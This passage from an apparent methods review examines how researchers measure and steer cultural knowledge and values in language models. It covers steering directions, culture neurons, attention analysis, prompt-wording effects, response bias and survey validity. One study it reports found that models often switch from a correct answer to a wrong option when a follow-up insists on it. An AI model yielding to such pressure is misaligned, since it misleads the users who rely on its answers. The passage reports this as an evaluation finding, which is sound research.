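Steering worked best on cities and names, where the model only has to recognise which option is local. It helped much less on the two broader sets of cultural questions. A direction calculated from English prompts closed about 30% of the gap on each set, well below the effect of stating the country in the prompt.

Two further results are evidence that the direction is related to culture. Subtracting it made the answers more American, and there is no reason to expect a general disturbance to push answers in opposite directions when its sign changes. A direction calculated only from questions about names also raised the share of local answers about cities from 42.6% to 66.7%, so it can't just encode a name such as "Sergey". It could still mean "not American", because one option was always American. Veselovsky and colleagues checked this with questions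 whose options each came from a different culture, and report a similar improvement.

They also argue that steering causes less stereotyping than stating the country does. They had models write 30 stories for each of 24 prompts and measured how similar the stories were. For Gemma 2 9B in Turkish, the average similarity was 0.396 with the language alone, 0.434 with the country stated and 0.411 with steering. These differences are small, and giving every story the same setting should increase similarity somewhat. A language model used as a judge also rated the steered stories as less stereotyped, but no readers from the countries took part.

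### Steering with interpretable features

*Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* builds its directions from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers can often tell what a feature represents from the texts that activate it. In Gemma 2 9B, for example, Greece, Italy, Spain and Turkey shared a feature for olives and olive oil, and 18 of the 22 countries tested shared one for tea.

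The researchers' country probe for Gemma 2 9B had a macro-F1 score of 53.2%, compared with 4.5% by chance. Macro-F1 is the average across countries of a score that accounts for both false alarms and misses. The probe scored above 30% at every layer, so the researchers steered all layers instead of choosing a few.

They then selected the features that carried the most information about the country and averaged their activity over statements about each country to get its profile. To steer the model towards Greece, they subtracted the average profile of the other 21 countries from the Greek profile, converted the difference into a direction in the hidden states, and added that direction during generation.

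The researchers also used these profiles to identify the model's defaults. When a creative writing prompt gave no country, 33.1% of Gemma's responses were closest to the US profile and 26.9% to the UK profile, or 60% together. This method always assigns a nearest country, even to a story with no cultural content, and the list includes England and Scotland as well as the United Kingdom. So although the 60% is good evidence of an English-speaking default, it is a poor estimate of how many stories are recognisably American or British. Steering spread the responses more evenly across countries than stating the user's country did. However, the researchers measured this spread with the same features they had amplified, so it isn't independent evidence that steering worked.

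Two language models also compared the stories in pairs. Steering without a stated country beat the prompt "I am from …" on cultural faithfulness in 48% of comparisons and lost in 24%. On rarity, the use of less common cultural details, it won 53% and lost 17%. Steering combined with the prompt beat the prompt alone in 55% of comparisons on faithfulness and 59% on rarity.

The comparison favours steering because the researchers tuned the steering strength but not the wording of the explicit prompt. For each country, they chose the smallest strength at which the steered stories remained fluent and scored higher on culture than those from the explicit prompt. Unless they chose the strengths on separate stories, some of steering's advantage comes from that selection. An explicit prompt such as "I am from Thailand" is also a weak way to ask for a story set in Thailand.

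Steering alone won 19 of 25 comparisons for Thailand and lost 3, but for Egypt it won 5 and lost 11. When the prompt also named Egypt, steering won 13 and lost 5. The researchers suggest that the steering direction contains relevant knowledge about Egypt but doesn't identify the country clearly enough by itself.

In this study, steering worked better than naming the country in the prompt, but in the experiments of Veselovsky and colleagues it worked much worse. The difference in tasks may explain this. A steering direction that adds olives and festivals to a story can raise a judge's rating without helping the model choose the right answer to a factual question. Neither study tested whether steering brings a model's stated values closer to those of a country's residents.

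### Using patching to read a state

Yu, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Entangled in Representations*, use patching to turn hidden states into words. Their tool, CultureScope, shares its name with an unrelated benchmark. The model first answers a question such as "What is the most popular domestic vacation spot for people from Greece?" The researchers add up the hidden states of the nouns and verbs in its answer and copy the result into another prompt, which contains a list of unrelated items ending in a placeholder. The model continues the list, perhaps with "Rhodes, Crete, Istanbul". The researchers keep the items closest in meaning to the original question and treat them as the knowledge behind the answer.

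From these lists they calculate a cultural flattening score, which measures how much of one country's distinctive content also appears for another. For an item k and a country y, they compare the observed count g with the count E expected if the item were spread evenly:

χ(k, y) = max(0, g − E)² / E

The score from Greece to Turkey adds up the Greek values of all items whose Turkish value is above zero. Suppose the model lists 1,000 items, including 100 for Greece and 100 for Turkey. "Island" appears 20 times, so its expected count is 2 for each country. If it appears 10 times for Greece and 4 times for Turkey, its Greek value is (10 − 2)²/2 = 32 and its Turkish value is (4 − 2)²/2 = 2. "Island" then adds 32 to the score from Greece to Turkey and 2 to the score from Turkey to Greece.

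With one fewer mention for Turkey, the score would still gain 32, but with two fewer it would gain nothing, so the score can depend heavily on a single word. The filter introduces another bias because it compares each item with a question that names the country. This favours items associated with that country and may hide some of the overlap the researchers are looking for.

Yu and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 14 countries and concluded that the models absorb distinctive content into dominant cultures. They found less of this for countries with few resources online, probably because the models know little about them. However, for Llama 3.1 on English questions, relatively little of other countries' distinctive content also appeared for the United States or the United Kingdom. Chelombitko and colleagues, who placed the problem in the output stage, point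 out that one model could have both kinds of failure. The flattening score measures only what an internal state contains. Showing how much the overlap matters would require testing whether removing it improves the answers.

### Two ways to find culture neurons

Some researchers look for individual neurons that handle culture. Namazifard and Galke (2025), in *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, used activation statistics. They collected texts from six cultures, including proverbs, survey statements and poetry, and counted how often each neuron was active on each culture's texts. They rescaled the six frequencies to sum to 1 and calculated their entropy:

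entropy = −Σ p ln p

A neuron equally active for all six cultures has an entropy of ln 6 = 1.79. Suppose a neuron is instead active on 30% of the tokens in Persian texts and 2% in each of the others. Its rescaled frequencies are 0.75 for Persian and 0.05 for each other culture, so its entropy is 0.96. The researchers labelled the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy as culture neurons. They looked only at the feed-forward part of each layer, which processes each token separately after attention has combined information from several tokens.

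Most of the texts for a culture are in its own language, so many of the culture neurons may respond to Persian words, for example, rather than to Iranian culture. To correct for this, Namazifard and Galke used the same method to find language neurons from Wikipedia text and removed them from the set of culture neurons. On average, 56.7% of the culture neurons remained. In Llama 3.1 8B, switching off all the culture neurons by setting their outputs to zero made the model worse at predicting text from the culture concerned, and the remaining "pure" neurons accounted for about 76% of that effect. Switching off the same number of random neurons had almost no effect.

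Removing the language neurons only partly controls for language. A neuron that narrowly misses the 1% cutoff for language still counts as purely cultural. Wikipedia is also written in a formal style, so neurons for slang, dialect or verse would not be removed. Predicting the next word of a Persian poem is also a different task from answering a question about Iran.

Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*, instead ranked neurons by their estimated effect on correct answers. The attribution score is

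score = activation × (change in the probability of the correct answer per unit of activation)

If a neuron's activation is 0.5 and the probability rises by 0.02 per unit of activation, the score is 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01, so switching the neuron off should lower the probability by about one percentage point. This approximation scores all neurons at once, whereas switching them off one at a time could take a million or more runs.

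The researchers calculated each neuron's score on BLEnD's multiple-choice questions about food, work and sport. They then subtracted its score on the same answer options without the question, to remove neurons that only help with the format. They also excluded neurons that matter for finding a country's name in a short passage. This left between 0.65% and 0.82% of the neurons, depending on the model, mostly in the early and middle layers.

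These small shares are partly due to the chosen cutoffs of 1% of feed-forward neurons and 0.2% of attention neurons. When Yamamoto and colleagues raised the feed-forward cutoff from 1% to 3% in Gemma 3 12B, its BLEnD accuracy fell by only another 2.6 points, while its accuracy on general common-sense questions fell by 5.9. Most of the neurons with a specifically cultural effect were therefore already in the 1% group.

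The table shows the effect of switching these neurons off in two of the six models. The BLEnD questions come from topics the researchers did not use to find the neurons.

| Test | Gemma 3 12B: intact | Culture neurons off | Random neurons off | Llama 3.1 8B: intact | Culture neurons off | Random neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEnD (everyday customs) | 64.2 | 37.9 | 63.6 | 60.2 | 32.2 | 57.8 |
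| CulturalBench (cultural facts) | 78.1 | 62.0 | 77.3 | 70.5 | 36.9 | 67.3 |
| NormAd (etiquette) | 58.5 | 52.0 | 57.6 | 47.7 | 37.7 | 43.9 |
| World Values Survey answers | 64.1 | 58.5 | 64.0 | 64.1 | 51.7 | 61.6 |
| CommonsenseQA | 79.7 | 75.1 | 79.2 | 76.7 | 52.0 | 72.8 |
| QNLI (does a text answer a question?) | 75.4 | 72.8 | 75.5 | 64.4 | 48.6 | 55.8 |
| MRPC (do two sentences match?) | 78.0 | 78.7 | 78.2 | 73.9 | 69.4 | 70.5 |

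Gemma's losses were mostly on cultural tests. Random guessing scores 25% on BLEnD, so Gemma lost about two thirds of its advantage over guessing. Llama also lost nearly 25 points on common-sense questions, which doesn't fit the paper's general claim that other abilities remain largely intact.

Even Gemma's result doesn't establish that the neurons are specific to culture. A model can solve QNLI and MRPC from the text in the prompt, whereas the cultural tests require it to recall facts. CommonsenseQA also requires recall, and scores on it fell in all six models. So the neurons might help retrieve many kinds of everyday facts. Testing the models on unrelated facts, such as chemistry or the dates of battles, would help distinguish these explanations.

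Switching the neurons off made three of the six models significantly worse at predicting World Values Survey answers, but scores rose slightly in Phi-4 and Falcon3 10B.

Yamamoto and colleagues also looked for neurons tied to one country. Switching off the neurons tied to Mexico usually hurt performance most on questions about Mexico, followed by questions about Spain. Gemma's most important neuron for Iran contributed to only 38% of the correctly answered questions about Iran. It therefore seems to support particular pieces of knowledge rather than activate the model's knowledge of Iran as a whole. The etiquette test showed no clear national pattern.

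### When the two methods disagree

The activation method placed culture neurons mainly in the upper layers, while the gradient method placed them lower down. Yamamoto and colleagues repeated the activation method on Gemma 3 12B and could not reproduce its main result. After they removed the language neurons, only 60 Danish and 80 German culture neurons remained, compared with 2,462 Chinese ones. Switching off the remaining neurons hardly affected how well the model predicted cultural texts or answered cultural questions. Yamamoto and colleagues suspect that most of the original culture neurons are really language neurons.

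The replication used the instruction-tuned version of Gemma, while Namazifard and Galke used the base version, and other settings may have differed too. The cultural questions were also in English, the language in which switching these neurons off had the least effect. The failed replication is a good reason to doubt that the activation method isolates culture, but it doesn't refute the original result for the base model.

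There is better evidence on whether the neurons found by the gradient method handle only English. Yamamoto and colleagues found the neurons with English questions, then tested the models on short-answer questions in 13 languages. Gemma's accuracy fell from 51.1% to 42.8% when they switched these neurons off, compared with 49.1% when they switched off random neurons. The effect carries over to other languages, so the neurons can't be handling only English.

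Language and culture may be hard to separate completely. Ying, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Language and Culture for Evaluating Multilingual Large Language Models*, compared the neurons that were highly active when a model answered the same question in English and in another language. More neurons were specific to the other language when the question was about that language's own culture than when it was about the United States. Models also tended to answer questions about a culture better in that culture's language. For example, eight models averaged 8.8 points higher on questions about China in Chinese than in English. This is a correlation, so it doesn't show that the additional neurons caused the better answers.

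### Attention weights as evidence

Attention weights seem to offer a simple test of whether a model uses a cultural cue. If the last token draws heavily on the word "Thailand" just before the model answers, the country presumably matters. A layer has many attention heads, each with its own set of weights, and the usual measure averages over them:

average attention = (1/H) Σ_h A_h(last token → "Thailand")

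where H is the number of heads and A_h is the weight in head h. With four heads and weights of 0.40, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01, the average is 0.11. In a prompt of 40 tokens, equal attention to every token would give 0.025, so "Thailand" receives more than four times its even share. But four heads with weights of 0.11 each would give the same average, although in the first case almost all the attention comes from one head.

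A large attention weight on "Thailand" doesn't guarantee a large effect on the answer, because the head multiplies the weight by information taken from that token, and this information may contribute little. The country may also affect the answer when the weight is small, because earlier layers may already have copied information from "Thailand" to later tokens, which the last token can attend to instead.

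Few studies have measured attention to cultural cues directly. Yu and colleagues come closest, but they measured attention to the answer options, not the country's name. As in BLEnD, the wrong options came from other countries, so a question about family games in China might offer yutnori, which is Korean. The researchers averaged the attention from the last token to each option over all layers, and report that it shows the same Western dominance as their flattening score. They did not test whether changing the attention changed the answers.

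In a study of social bias, *Attention Speaks Volumes*, Adiga, Nushi and Chandrasekaran (2024) changed models' attention to reduce their preference for one answer over another. The prompts mention two people and ask which one fits a description, without giving enough information to decide. For each prompt, they found the three layers with the most attention to the person the model favoured, then reduced that attention until the two answers were as close to equally likely as possible. Their score averages exp(1 − b) over the prompts, where b is the probability of the favoured answer divided by that of the other, so 1 means no preference. On questions about nationality, the score rose from 0.498 to 0.661 for Llama 3 8B and from 0.356 to 0.727 for the older GPT-J.

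In GPT-J, changing the selected layers worked better than changing random ones. This is partly expected, because a 90% cut removes more attention from a large weight than from a small one. Reducing attention to any option may also make the model less likely to choose it, whether or not the model originally preferred it because of bias. The experiment shows that attention to the options affects the choice, but not that the bias originates in those layers.

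Another weakness is that Adiga and colleagues count attention only to the first token of a name, even when the name has several. "Grandfather" and "grandson" may share a first token, and the model hasn't yet processed the rest of the name at that point. For country names, an evaluator should add up the attention to all the tokens in each name.

A translation study gives the clearest reason for caution about average attention. In *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026) tested whether attention heads help a model use earlier sentences, for example to choose the right German pronoun. A head may attend to the relevant word on average. It may also be necessary, meaning that accuracy falls when the researchers set its attention to that word to 1%, or beneficial, meaning that accuracy rises when they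 set it to 99%.

These properties often didn't occur together. Several heads in EuroLLM 1.7B attended strongly to the relevant word, but raising their attention to 99% didn't improve accuracy. Maka and colleagues also varied the attention of two such heads from 1% to 99%. Accuracy didn't fall significantly even at low attention, so the lack of improvement can't be explained just by these heads already attending enough. They suspect that other heads do the same job. Forcing a different head to attend to a relevant word raised accuracy by 3.6 points from 83.1%.

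The same test would work for cultural cues. An evaluator could force each head's attention to "Thailand" down to 1% and check whether the answer moves back towards the one given without a country. As a control, reducing attention to "14" in "My house number is 14" would show how much the answer changes from the disturbance alone. Testing every head separately is slow, but Maka and colleagues used gradients to pick out the most promising 3% of combinations of head and word, which reduced the computation by more than 96%. If no single head has an effect, the evaluator should test several together, since one may compensate for another.

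## Finding out why a change of wording changed the result

Testing attention heads one by one is slow, and an evaluator can find simpler explanations for many wording effects from the outputs alone. A score may change because the scoring program misread some replies, the model tends to answer in a certain way, one prompt failed to elicit information the model can produce, or the new wording changed the prompt's meaning. It makes sense to check the scoring first because this usually requires no new requests to the model.

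### Errors in reading the answers

A model might reply "B" to one wording and "I'd go with the second option" to another. A program that looks for a letter accepts the first reply and rejects the second, so the score changes even though the answer is the same. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that such scoring errors explain much of the prompt sensitivity that other researchers have reported. They gave seven models questions from six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates for each. For multiple-choice questions, the usual scoring method compared the probabilities of the options. They also had another model read each written reply and judge whether it matched the correct answer.

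With the usual method, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on a set of school science questions ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across templates, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.005. The rankings of four open models also became more consistent, with the average correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92. The paper gives a range of 0.17 for Gemma's judged scores, but 12 scores with that range would have a standard deviation of at least 0.035, so the true range is probably 0.017.

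Better scoring did not remove all the sensitivity. On a harder set of science questions, the average correlation for the same four models rose only from 0.15 to 0.50. When people checked the replies to 300 questions, 27% of the questions had a right answer under some templates and a wrong one under others. Such changes can cancel out and leave average accuracy steady. The comparison also changed more than the scoring, because option probabilities and written replies are different outputs and may really disagree. The judge had a correct answer to compare with, which questions about values lack.

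In a study closer to cultural testing, Rupprecht and colleagues checked several ways of extracting answers to World Values Survey questions against a hand-labelled sample. Language models used to extract the answers were right 77% to 97.5% of the time, while a carefully written text-matching rule made no errors. Even with that rule, paraphrasing changed the answers of all nine models they tested. Scoring errors can therefore cause very large swings, but they aren't the only cause of prompt sensitivity. To find out how much they contribute, an evaluator should have someone read a sample of replies to each wording, without knowing which wording produced which reply, and then recalculate the shift from those readings.

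### Refusals that only some wordings trigger

A small change of wording can affect whether a model refuses a question. If the evaluator leaves refusals out of the average, the score can change even when the model's other answers stay the same. Suppose a model's ten answers average 5.0 under one wording. Under another wording, it refuses two questions it had answered with a 1 and answers the rest as before. The remaining eight answers average 6.0.

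If the result changed only because the model refused different questions under each wording, the difference would disappear when the evaluator compared only the questions the model answered under both. The evaluator can also fill in the missing answers with the lowest and then the highest possible values to find the limits of what refusals could explain.

Rupprecht and colleagues directly varied the opportunity to refuse. Removing the "don't know" option changed Llama 3.3 70B's distribution of answers on 27% of the questions, and adding a plea not to refuse changed it on 18%. These figures are upper limits because any difference between two sets of 25 sampled answers counted as a change. Didenko and colleagues warn against treating a refusal as a sign of a model's values, since refusals partly reflect regulations and safety policies that vary between countries.

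### A preference for a label or position

Rewording a prompt often changes its layout too, which may change a model's preference for certain labels. Hua and colleagues found that replacing "A:" with "(1)" completely reversed the ranking of four open models on the school science questions. Counterbalancing reduces the effect of such preferences but doesn't show whether the model favours a label or a place in the list.

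Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, tested whether models prefer certain answer letters or certain positions in the list. They measured how much a model's accuracy varied with the letter of the correct answer. For GPT-3.5-turbo on a general knowledge test, the standard deviation across letters was 5.5 percentage points. It was still 5.1 when they shuffled the letters, so that the list might run B, D, A, C, but fell to 1.0 when they removed the letters and asked for the text of the option. This model's preference was therefore mainly for letters. Some other models still clearly preferred certain positions, and all the models tested are now old, so an evaluator has to repeat the test on the model in question.

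Questions about values have no correct answers, but the evaluator can still test whether the model prefers a particular letter by reordering the letters and leaving the texts in place. If the model's choice moves with the letter, it prefers the label. If it keeps choosing the same text, the evaluator should restore the usual letter order and rearrange the texts to see whether the model prefers that text or its place in the list.

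Evaluators have to measure a model's preference for the first or second text separately for each wording, because it may vary. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 chose the first text 11% of the time in one run and 49% in another run of the same comparison on the same day.

### Agreement regardless of content

Psychologists detect a tendency to agree with every statement by including items with opposite meanings, such as "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". Someone who rates both at 4 on a scale from 1 to 5 reveals little about how anxious they are.

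Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, applied this idea to 56 models, using 29 scales and tasks on personality and risk-taking. If F is the average answer to items worded towards a trait, R the average answer to items worded against it, and m the midpoint of the scale, then

response bias = (F + R)/2 − m

trait = m + (F − R)/2

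The person who gave two 4s has a bias of +1 and a trait score of 3, the midpoint. Someone who answered 4 and 2 would have no bias and a trait score of 4.

Among 20,993 people, those with a higher F tended to have a lower R, as one would expect, with correlations between −0.69 and −0.82 for five personality traits. Among the models the correlations were positive, from +0.61 to +0.81, so models that gave high ratings to one kind of item also tended to give high ratings to its opposite. These figures come from the five scales of a single personality questionnaire, although Didenko and colleagues cite them as if they covered all 29 scales and tasks. Without the five models that gave the same number for every item, the models' correlations were still between +0.55 and +0.74.

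Meyer and colleagues calculate that response bias accounts for 81–90% of the variation between models and 9–16% of the variation between people. These percentages depend on how much the respondents differ, so if developers have trained all the models towards much the same personality, even a modest bias could account for most of the remaining variation between them. But even in the ten proprietary models, where the bias was about half as large as in the open-weight ones, it was more than twice that of the average person.

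"Agreement" only partly describes this bias, because some models leaned towards the high end of the scale and others towards the low end. Reversing the scale and excluding items with a negation did not remove the pattern. Meyer and colleagues don't know what causes it, and they did not test cultural values.

Their results are nevertheless a reason for caution about treating consistent answers as evidence of a trait. On scales whose items nearly all point the same way, the models' answers had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.85 to 0.96, which would normally suggest a coherent trait. On balanced scales, alpha fell to zero or below. A cultural questionnaire with items in only one direction could produce an equally high alpha from response bias alone.

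In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) used yes-or-no questions about legal texts to test agreement, and concluded that in English models tend to answer "no" whether "no" means agreement or disagreement. The published counts don't support this. For "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?", Braun compares the number of "no" answers, which mean "valid", with the number of times the model chose "void" when it saw both options. They should be compared with the number of times it chose "valid".

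A simpler check is to combine the answers to "Do you agree that…?" and "Do you disagree that…?". A consistent model says yes to exactly one of each pair, so its share of "yes" answers should be 50%. The counts give these shares:

| Model | English (%) | German (%) | Polish (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63 | 48 | 64 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 60 | 43 | 58 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 64 | 58 | 53 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65 | 67 | 81 |
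| GPT-4o | 49 | 50 | 66 |

Four of the five models lean towards "yes" in English and all five do in Polish, while the German results are mixed. An evaluator who measures the lean in English therefore can't assume it is the same in a translation. Some of this may come from difficulty with the double negative in the second question.

### A prompt that carries several signals

A new wording, like a first name used as a cultural cue, can change several things at once. The remedy is to vary each part separately. Awuni, Gyening and Owusu (2026), in *AfriSyCo*, did this in a study of how easily models abandon a correct answer. They asked seven open-weight models factual multiple-choice questions in six African languages. Whenever the first answer was right, they sent a follow-up in English that named a wrong option. It described the option either as a possible answer or as the correct one, and either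 did or didn't ask the model to verify the question independently. The models then chose the wrong option this often:

| Follow-up | No request to verify (%) | Request to verify (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Option named as possible | 54.1 | 26.8 |
| Option stated to be correct | 74.7 | 67.0 |

Comparing only "the correct answer is X" with "X is a possible answer, please verify" would show a difference of 48 points, but not which change caused it. The full table shows that the two parts interact, since stating that the option was correct added about 20 points without the request to verify and 40 with it. Missing replies don't explain the effect, because it was slightly larger in cases where every reply was readable.

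The same design works for cultural cues. If "I'm from Japan, so please give me suitable advice" changes the answers, the evaluator should also test "I'm from Japan" and "please give me suitable advice" separately.

### Knowledge that only some prompts reach

A model may answer correctly in one language and fail in another, as the study of ten mythologies found. To learn why, the evaluator can add the missing fact to the prompt in the weaker language and ask a question that requires it. If the model still fails, it probably has trouble with the language or the task. If it succeeds, and also answers correctly when given a hint that doesn't state the fact, then the model had the knowledge but the original prompt didn't elicit it.

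The effect of language also depends on the kind of question. In a 2025 study, Didenko and colleagues found that switching languages often changed a model's answers to short questions about Hofstede's dimensions more than switching models did. In GYROval, which describes concrete situations, Russian prompts changed the average score by only 0.029 on a scale from 0 to 1. They attribute the difference mainly to the added context, but the two studies also used different values and models.

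Even within one language, a prompt may fail to bring out something the model can do. To find out why, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, examined the internals of 13 models. They compared prompts that give instructions, such as "The capital city of Japan is", with prompts that give examples, such as "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:". The 17 main tasks were simple, such as naming capitals, antonyms and the makers of products, and the study was not about culture.

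Yang and colleagues applied the logit lens to the output of each attention head and found heads that produced words describing the task. For both prompts about Japan, one head in Llama 3.1 8B produced words such as "cities" and "towns". For a question about the maker of a car, the same head produced "companies". On average, 73% of these heads were the same for instructions and examples. Other heads, which they call retrieval heads, supply the answer, such as "Tokyo".

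Successful prompts usually activated more of the task heads, and activated them more strongly. When the task heads were only weakly active, the retrieval heads could follow some other association. Asked who makes the Bluesmobile, a car from the film *The Blues Brothers*, the model sometimes named the film instead of Dodge. A prompt could also activate a competing task. With "Hwasong-6: North Korea" among the examples, the model answered with the product's country, "America".

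Yang and colleagues tested whether the weak activation caused the errors. They averaged the task heads' outputs over successful prompts, copied the average into failed ones and increased its strength. This corrected some of the failures, and more of the retrieval heads then produced the right answer. In a related test, outputs from a different task, such as naming a country's currency, did not have the same effect. But the heads' contribution to performance ranged from about 10% to 90%, depending on the task, so they are only part of the explanation.

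A question such as "What do guests give at a wedding in Japan?" may fail for the same reason, if the prompt activates a general task such as "suggest a present" more strongly than "name a custom". Nobody has yet shown this for culture. A researcher could test it by finding attention heads whose output decodes to words such as "custom" or "tradition", then strengthening those heads when the model runs on the prompts that fail.

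Two other studies of models' internals are harder to use for diagnosing why a change of wording changed the result. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, found that the hidden states of prompts with the same meaning move apart from layer to layer in models of up to 4 billion parameters. Making the states identical at one layer reduced the difference in the outputs, but this would almost certainly happen whatever had driven the states apart.

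In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated how much each combination of words in a question contributed to the answer. When they changed only the prompt template, most of the important contributions reversed or changed by more than a factor of two, even if the answer stayed the same. Contributions were more stable in larger models, in instruction-tuned models and when prompts included worked examples. But the method hides every possible combination of words from the model, so it relies on many sentences that no user would write.

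### No settled answer to report

At temperature 0, a model that gives one option a probability of 51% and another 49% always chooses the first. Almost any rewording could reverse that choice, so looking for a special property of the new wording would be a waste of time. Answer probabilities, or repeated runs at a higher temperature, show such near-ties. If ten runs split 6–4 under one wording and 4–6 under the other, the difference could easily be due to chance.

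Most survey questions are not this close. In the study by Liu and colleagues, at least six of the eight prompts produced the same answer on 68.1% of the World Values Survey questions. A settled answer is most likely to be missing on the remaining third. Rupprecht and colleagues found that smaller models were less consistent when given the same prompt repeatedly and also tended to change their answers more when the wording changed.

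A model can average near the middle of the scale without being undecided. Didenko and colleagues (2025) found that two Russian models, YandexGPT and GigaChat, chose the individualist option in some scenarios and the collectivist option in others. Each choice may have been firm. Evaluators should therefore look at the spread of answers to each question before averaging over questions.

### When the new wording means something else

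Awuni and colleagues also tested follow-ups in the African languages themselves. When they paraphrased a follow-up in Twi, a language of Ghana, the number of cases in which Qwen3-8B switched to the wrong option fell from 34 of 48 (70.8%) to 2 (4.2%). The language and the questions stayed the same. The drop is far too large to be due to chance, and the parser could read every reply, so refusals and unreadable answers don't explain it. The model got only 48 of 100 four-option questions right at first, so about 17 of those correct answers were probably lucky guesses, but the same guesses were present under both wordings and so don't explain the drop either.

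The remaining explanation is the paraphrase itself, although the experiment can't show which feature of it mattered. The paraphrase may have endorsed the wrong option less firmly than the original wording did, which is difficult to avoid. Two native-speaking reviewers per language checked 36 templates for another set of follow-ups in the study. They agreed on whether to accept or revise 29 of them but proposed identical final text for only 23. Some of their disagreements were about how certain a sentence sounded.

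Awuni and colleagues conclude that wording is part of what such a test measures. This is reasonable when the change in wording alters something the test is meant to study. Their test is about how models respond to pressure, and a firmer endorsement applies more pressure, so it ought to have a larger effect. Wording can matter in a similar way in cultural questions. "Would you contradict your boss?" asks what someone would do, while "Is it right to contradict your boss?" asks what they approve of, so a model that answers them differently isn't necessarily unstable. The same explanation doesn't apply to replacing "Answers" with "ANSWERS", one of the changes Qin and colleagues tested, because it doesn't change what is being asked.

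For cases in between, such as the change from the "importance" to the "role" of God, the best test is to randomly split a group from the reference population and give each half one wording. If their answers shift as the model's do, the rewording has changed the question, but if their answers hardly shift, the problem lies with the model. The human shift needn't be zero, since people sometimes agree regardless of content, an effect that survey researchers put at around 10%, according to a review Braun cites. When a survey is too expensive, two native speakers who haven't seen the results can judge whether a sensible person might answer the two versions differently.

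### From a shift to its cause

Suppose an evaluator asks a model to answer as a person living in Thailand and rate 40 statements such as "Children should obey their parents without arguing", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average is 3.8, which suggests respect for authority. The evaluator then reverses the meaning of each statement, so that this one becomes "Children should be free to argue with their parents", and the average is 3.6. Reversing the scale to match the original statements gives 6 − 3.6 = 2.4, so the model's apparent respect for authority has dropped by 1.4 points.

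The evaluator reads 50 replies from each version and finds that the program recorded them all correctly. The model refused to answer a few statements, but the drop is still 1.4 on the 37 that it answered in both versions. Repeating each version five times moves the averages by no more than 0.1, so the model isn't answering at random. The persona and the language were the same throughout.

Next, the evaluator reverses the numbers, so that 1 means "strongly agree". The model still agrees with both sets of statements, scoring 3.7 and 3.5 after conversion to the original scale. If it had simply been choosing high numbers, it would now seem to disagree with both. The formulas of Meyer and colleagues, applied to the original answers, give a response bias of (3.8 + 3.6)/2 − 3 = +0.7 and a score for respect for authority of 3 + (3.8 − 3.6)/2 = 3.1.

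The statements may still not be true opposites, so the evaluator gives both versions to a group of Thai respondents, who average 3.9 on the original statements and 2.2 on the rewritten ones. Their response bias is only 0.05, which shows that people treat the statements as opposites, so the model's answers most likely shifted because it tends to agree with statements regardless of their content. As a last check, the evaluator can show the model both statements of each pair, in both orders, and ask which it prefers. If the score of 3.1 is right, the model should choose obedience only slightly more than half the time.

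## Checking the score against people and behaviour

A cultural score can stay the same through every change of wording without measuring culture. Psychologists call a test reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it measures what its creators claim. Reliability is necessary for validity but doesn't guarantee it. Nguyen and Ahmad's noise-to-signal ratio tests only reliability, although they call it a validity criterion.

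### A stable score that means nothing

A program that always chose the middle option on a survey would be perfectly reliable, because its answers wouldn't change if the question were paraphrased, the scale reversed or the prompt translated. Oppositely worded items wouldn't detect the problem either, because 3 out of 5 for a statement is consistent with 3 out of 5 for its opposite.

A program that always printed the middle answer, 3, would score well, as would a model that hedges on everything. If a country's residents are spread evenly over the answers 1 to 5, the middle answer is on average 1.2 steps away from theirs, which gives a soft score of 0.70. A program that always printed 1 would get 0.50. The program that always printed 3 would also have a nearest country, the one with the most moderate averages.

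Some real models also favour the middle of the scale, to a lesser degree. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) compared ten commercial models with respondents to a European survey. Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large tended to choose the midpoint, and they had the two highest alignment scores, 0.745 and 0.708. The other eight models scored between 0.58 and 0.70. Evaluators should publish the score of a program that always chooses the midpoint next to the models' scores, so that readers can see how much of a good result requires no knowledge of people.

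### Does the score predict behaviour?

Another check is whether a questionnaire score predicts what a model does in an ordinary task. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) tested this for sexism, racism and morality, but not culture, in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* They gave 17 models an established questionnaire on each subject, then a task in which the same attitude might show. The models wrote reference letters for men and women, recommended neighbourhoods to Black and white users moving to American cities, and gave advice on moral dilemmas.

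The questionnaires were moderately reliable. Rephrasing the items mostly left the models' answers unchanged, but reversing the options changed them more often. Scores on different questionnaires were also related as theory predicts. However, none of the scores predicted behaviour in the matching task. For sexism and racism the correlation was negative, so models that rejected prejudiced statements more firmly tended to show more bias in their letters and housing advice.

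Safety training could produce this pattern if it teaches a model to reject openly sexist statements without changing the adjectives it chooses for women. The exact correlations are uncertain because there are only 17 models, and many belong to the same families. The behavioural tasks may also fail to measure the intended trait. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) points out that researchers often use such tasks without independent evidence that they measure it.

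The evidence on cultural values is similar. Shen and colleagues found weak correlations between survey answers and everyday choices, and questionnaire profiles don't match free-text profiles. A direct check would be to have people from a country rate several models' advice without knowing which model wrote it. If the models with the best survey scores don't get better ratings, the survey score is a poor guide to the quality of the advice.

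### The effects of reasoning and sampling

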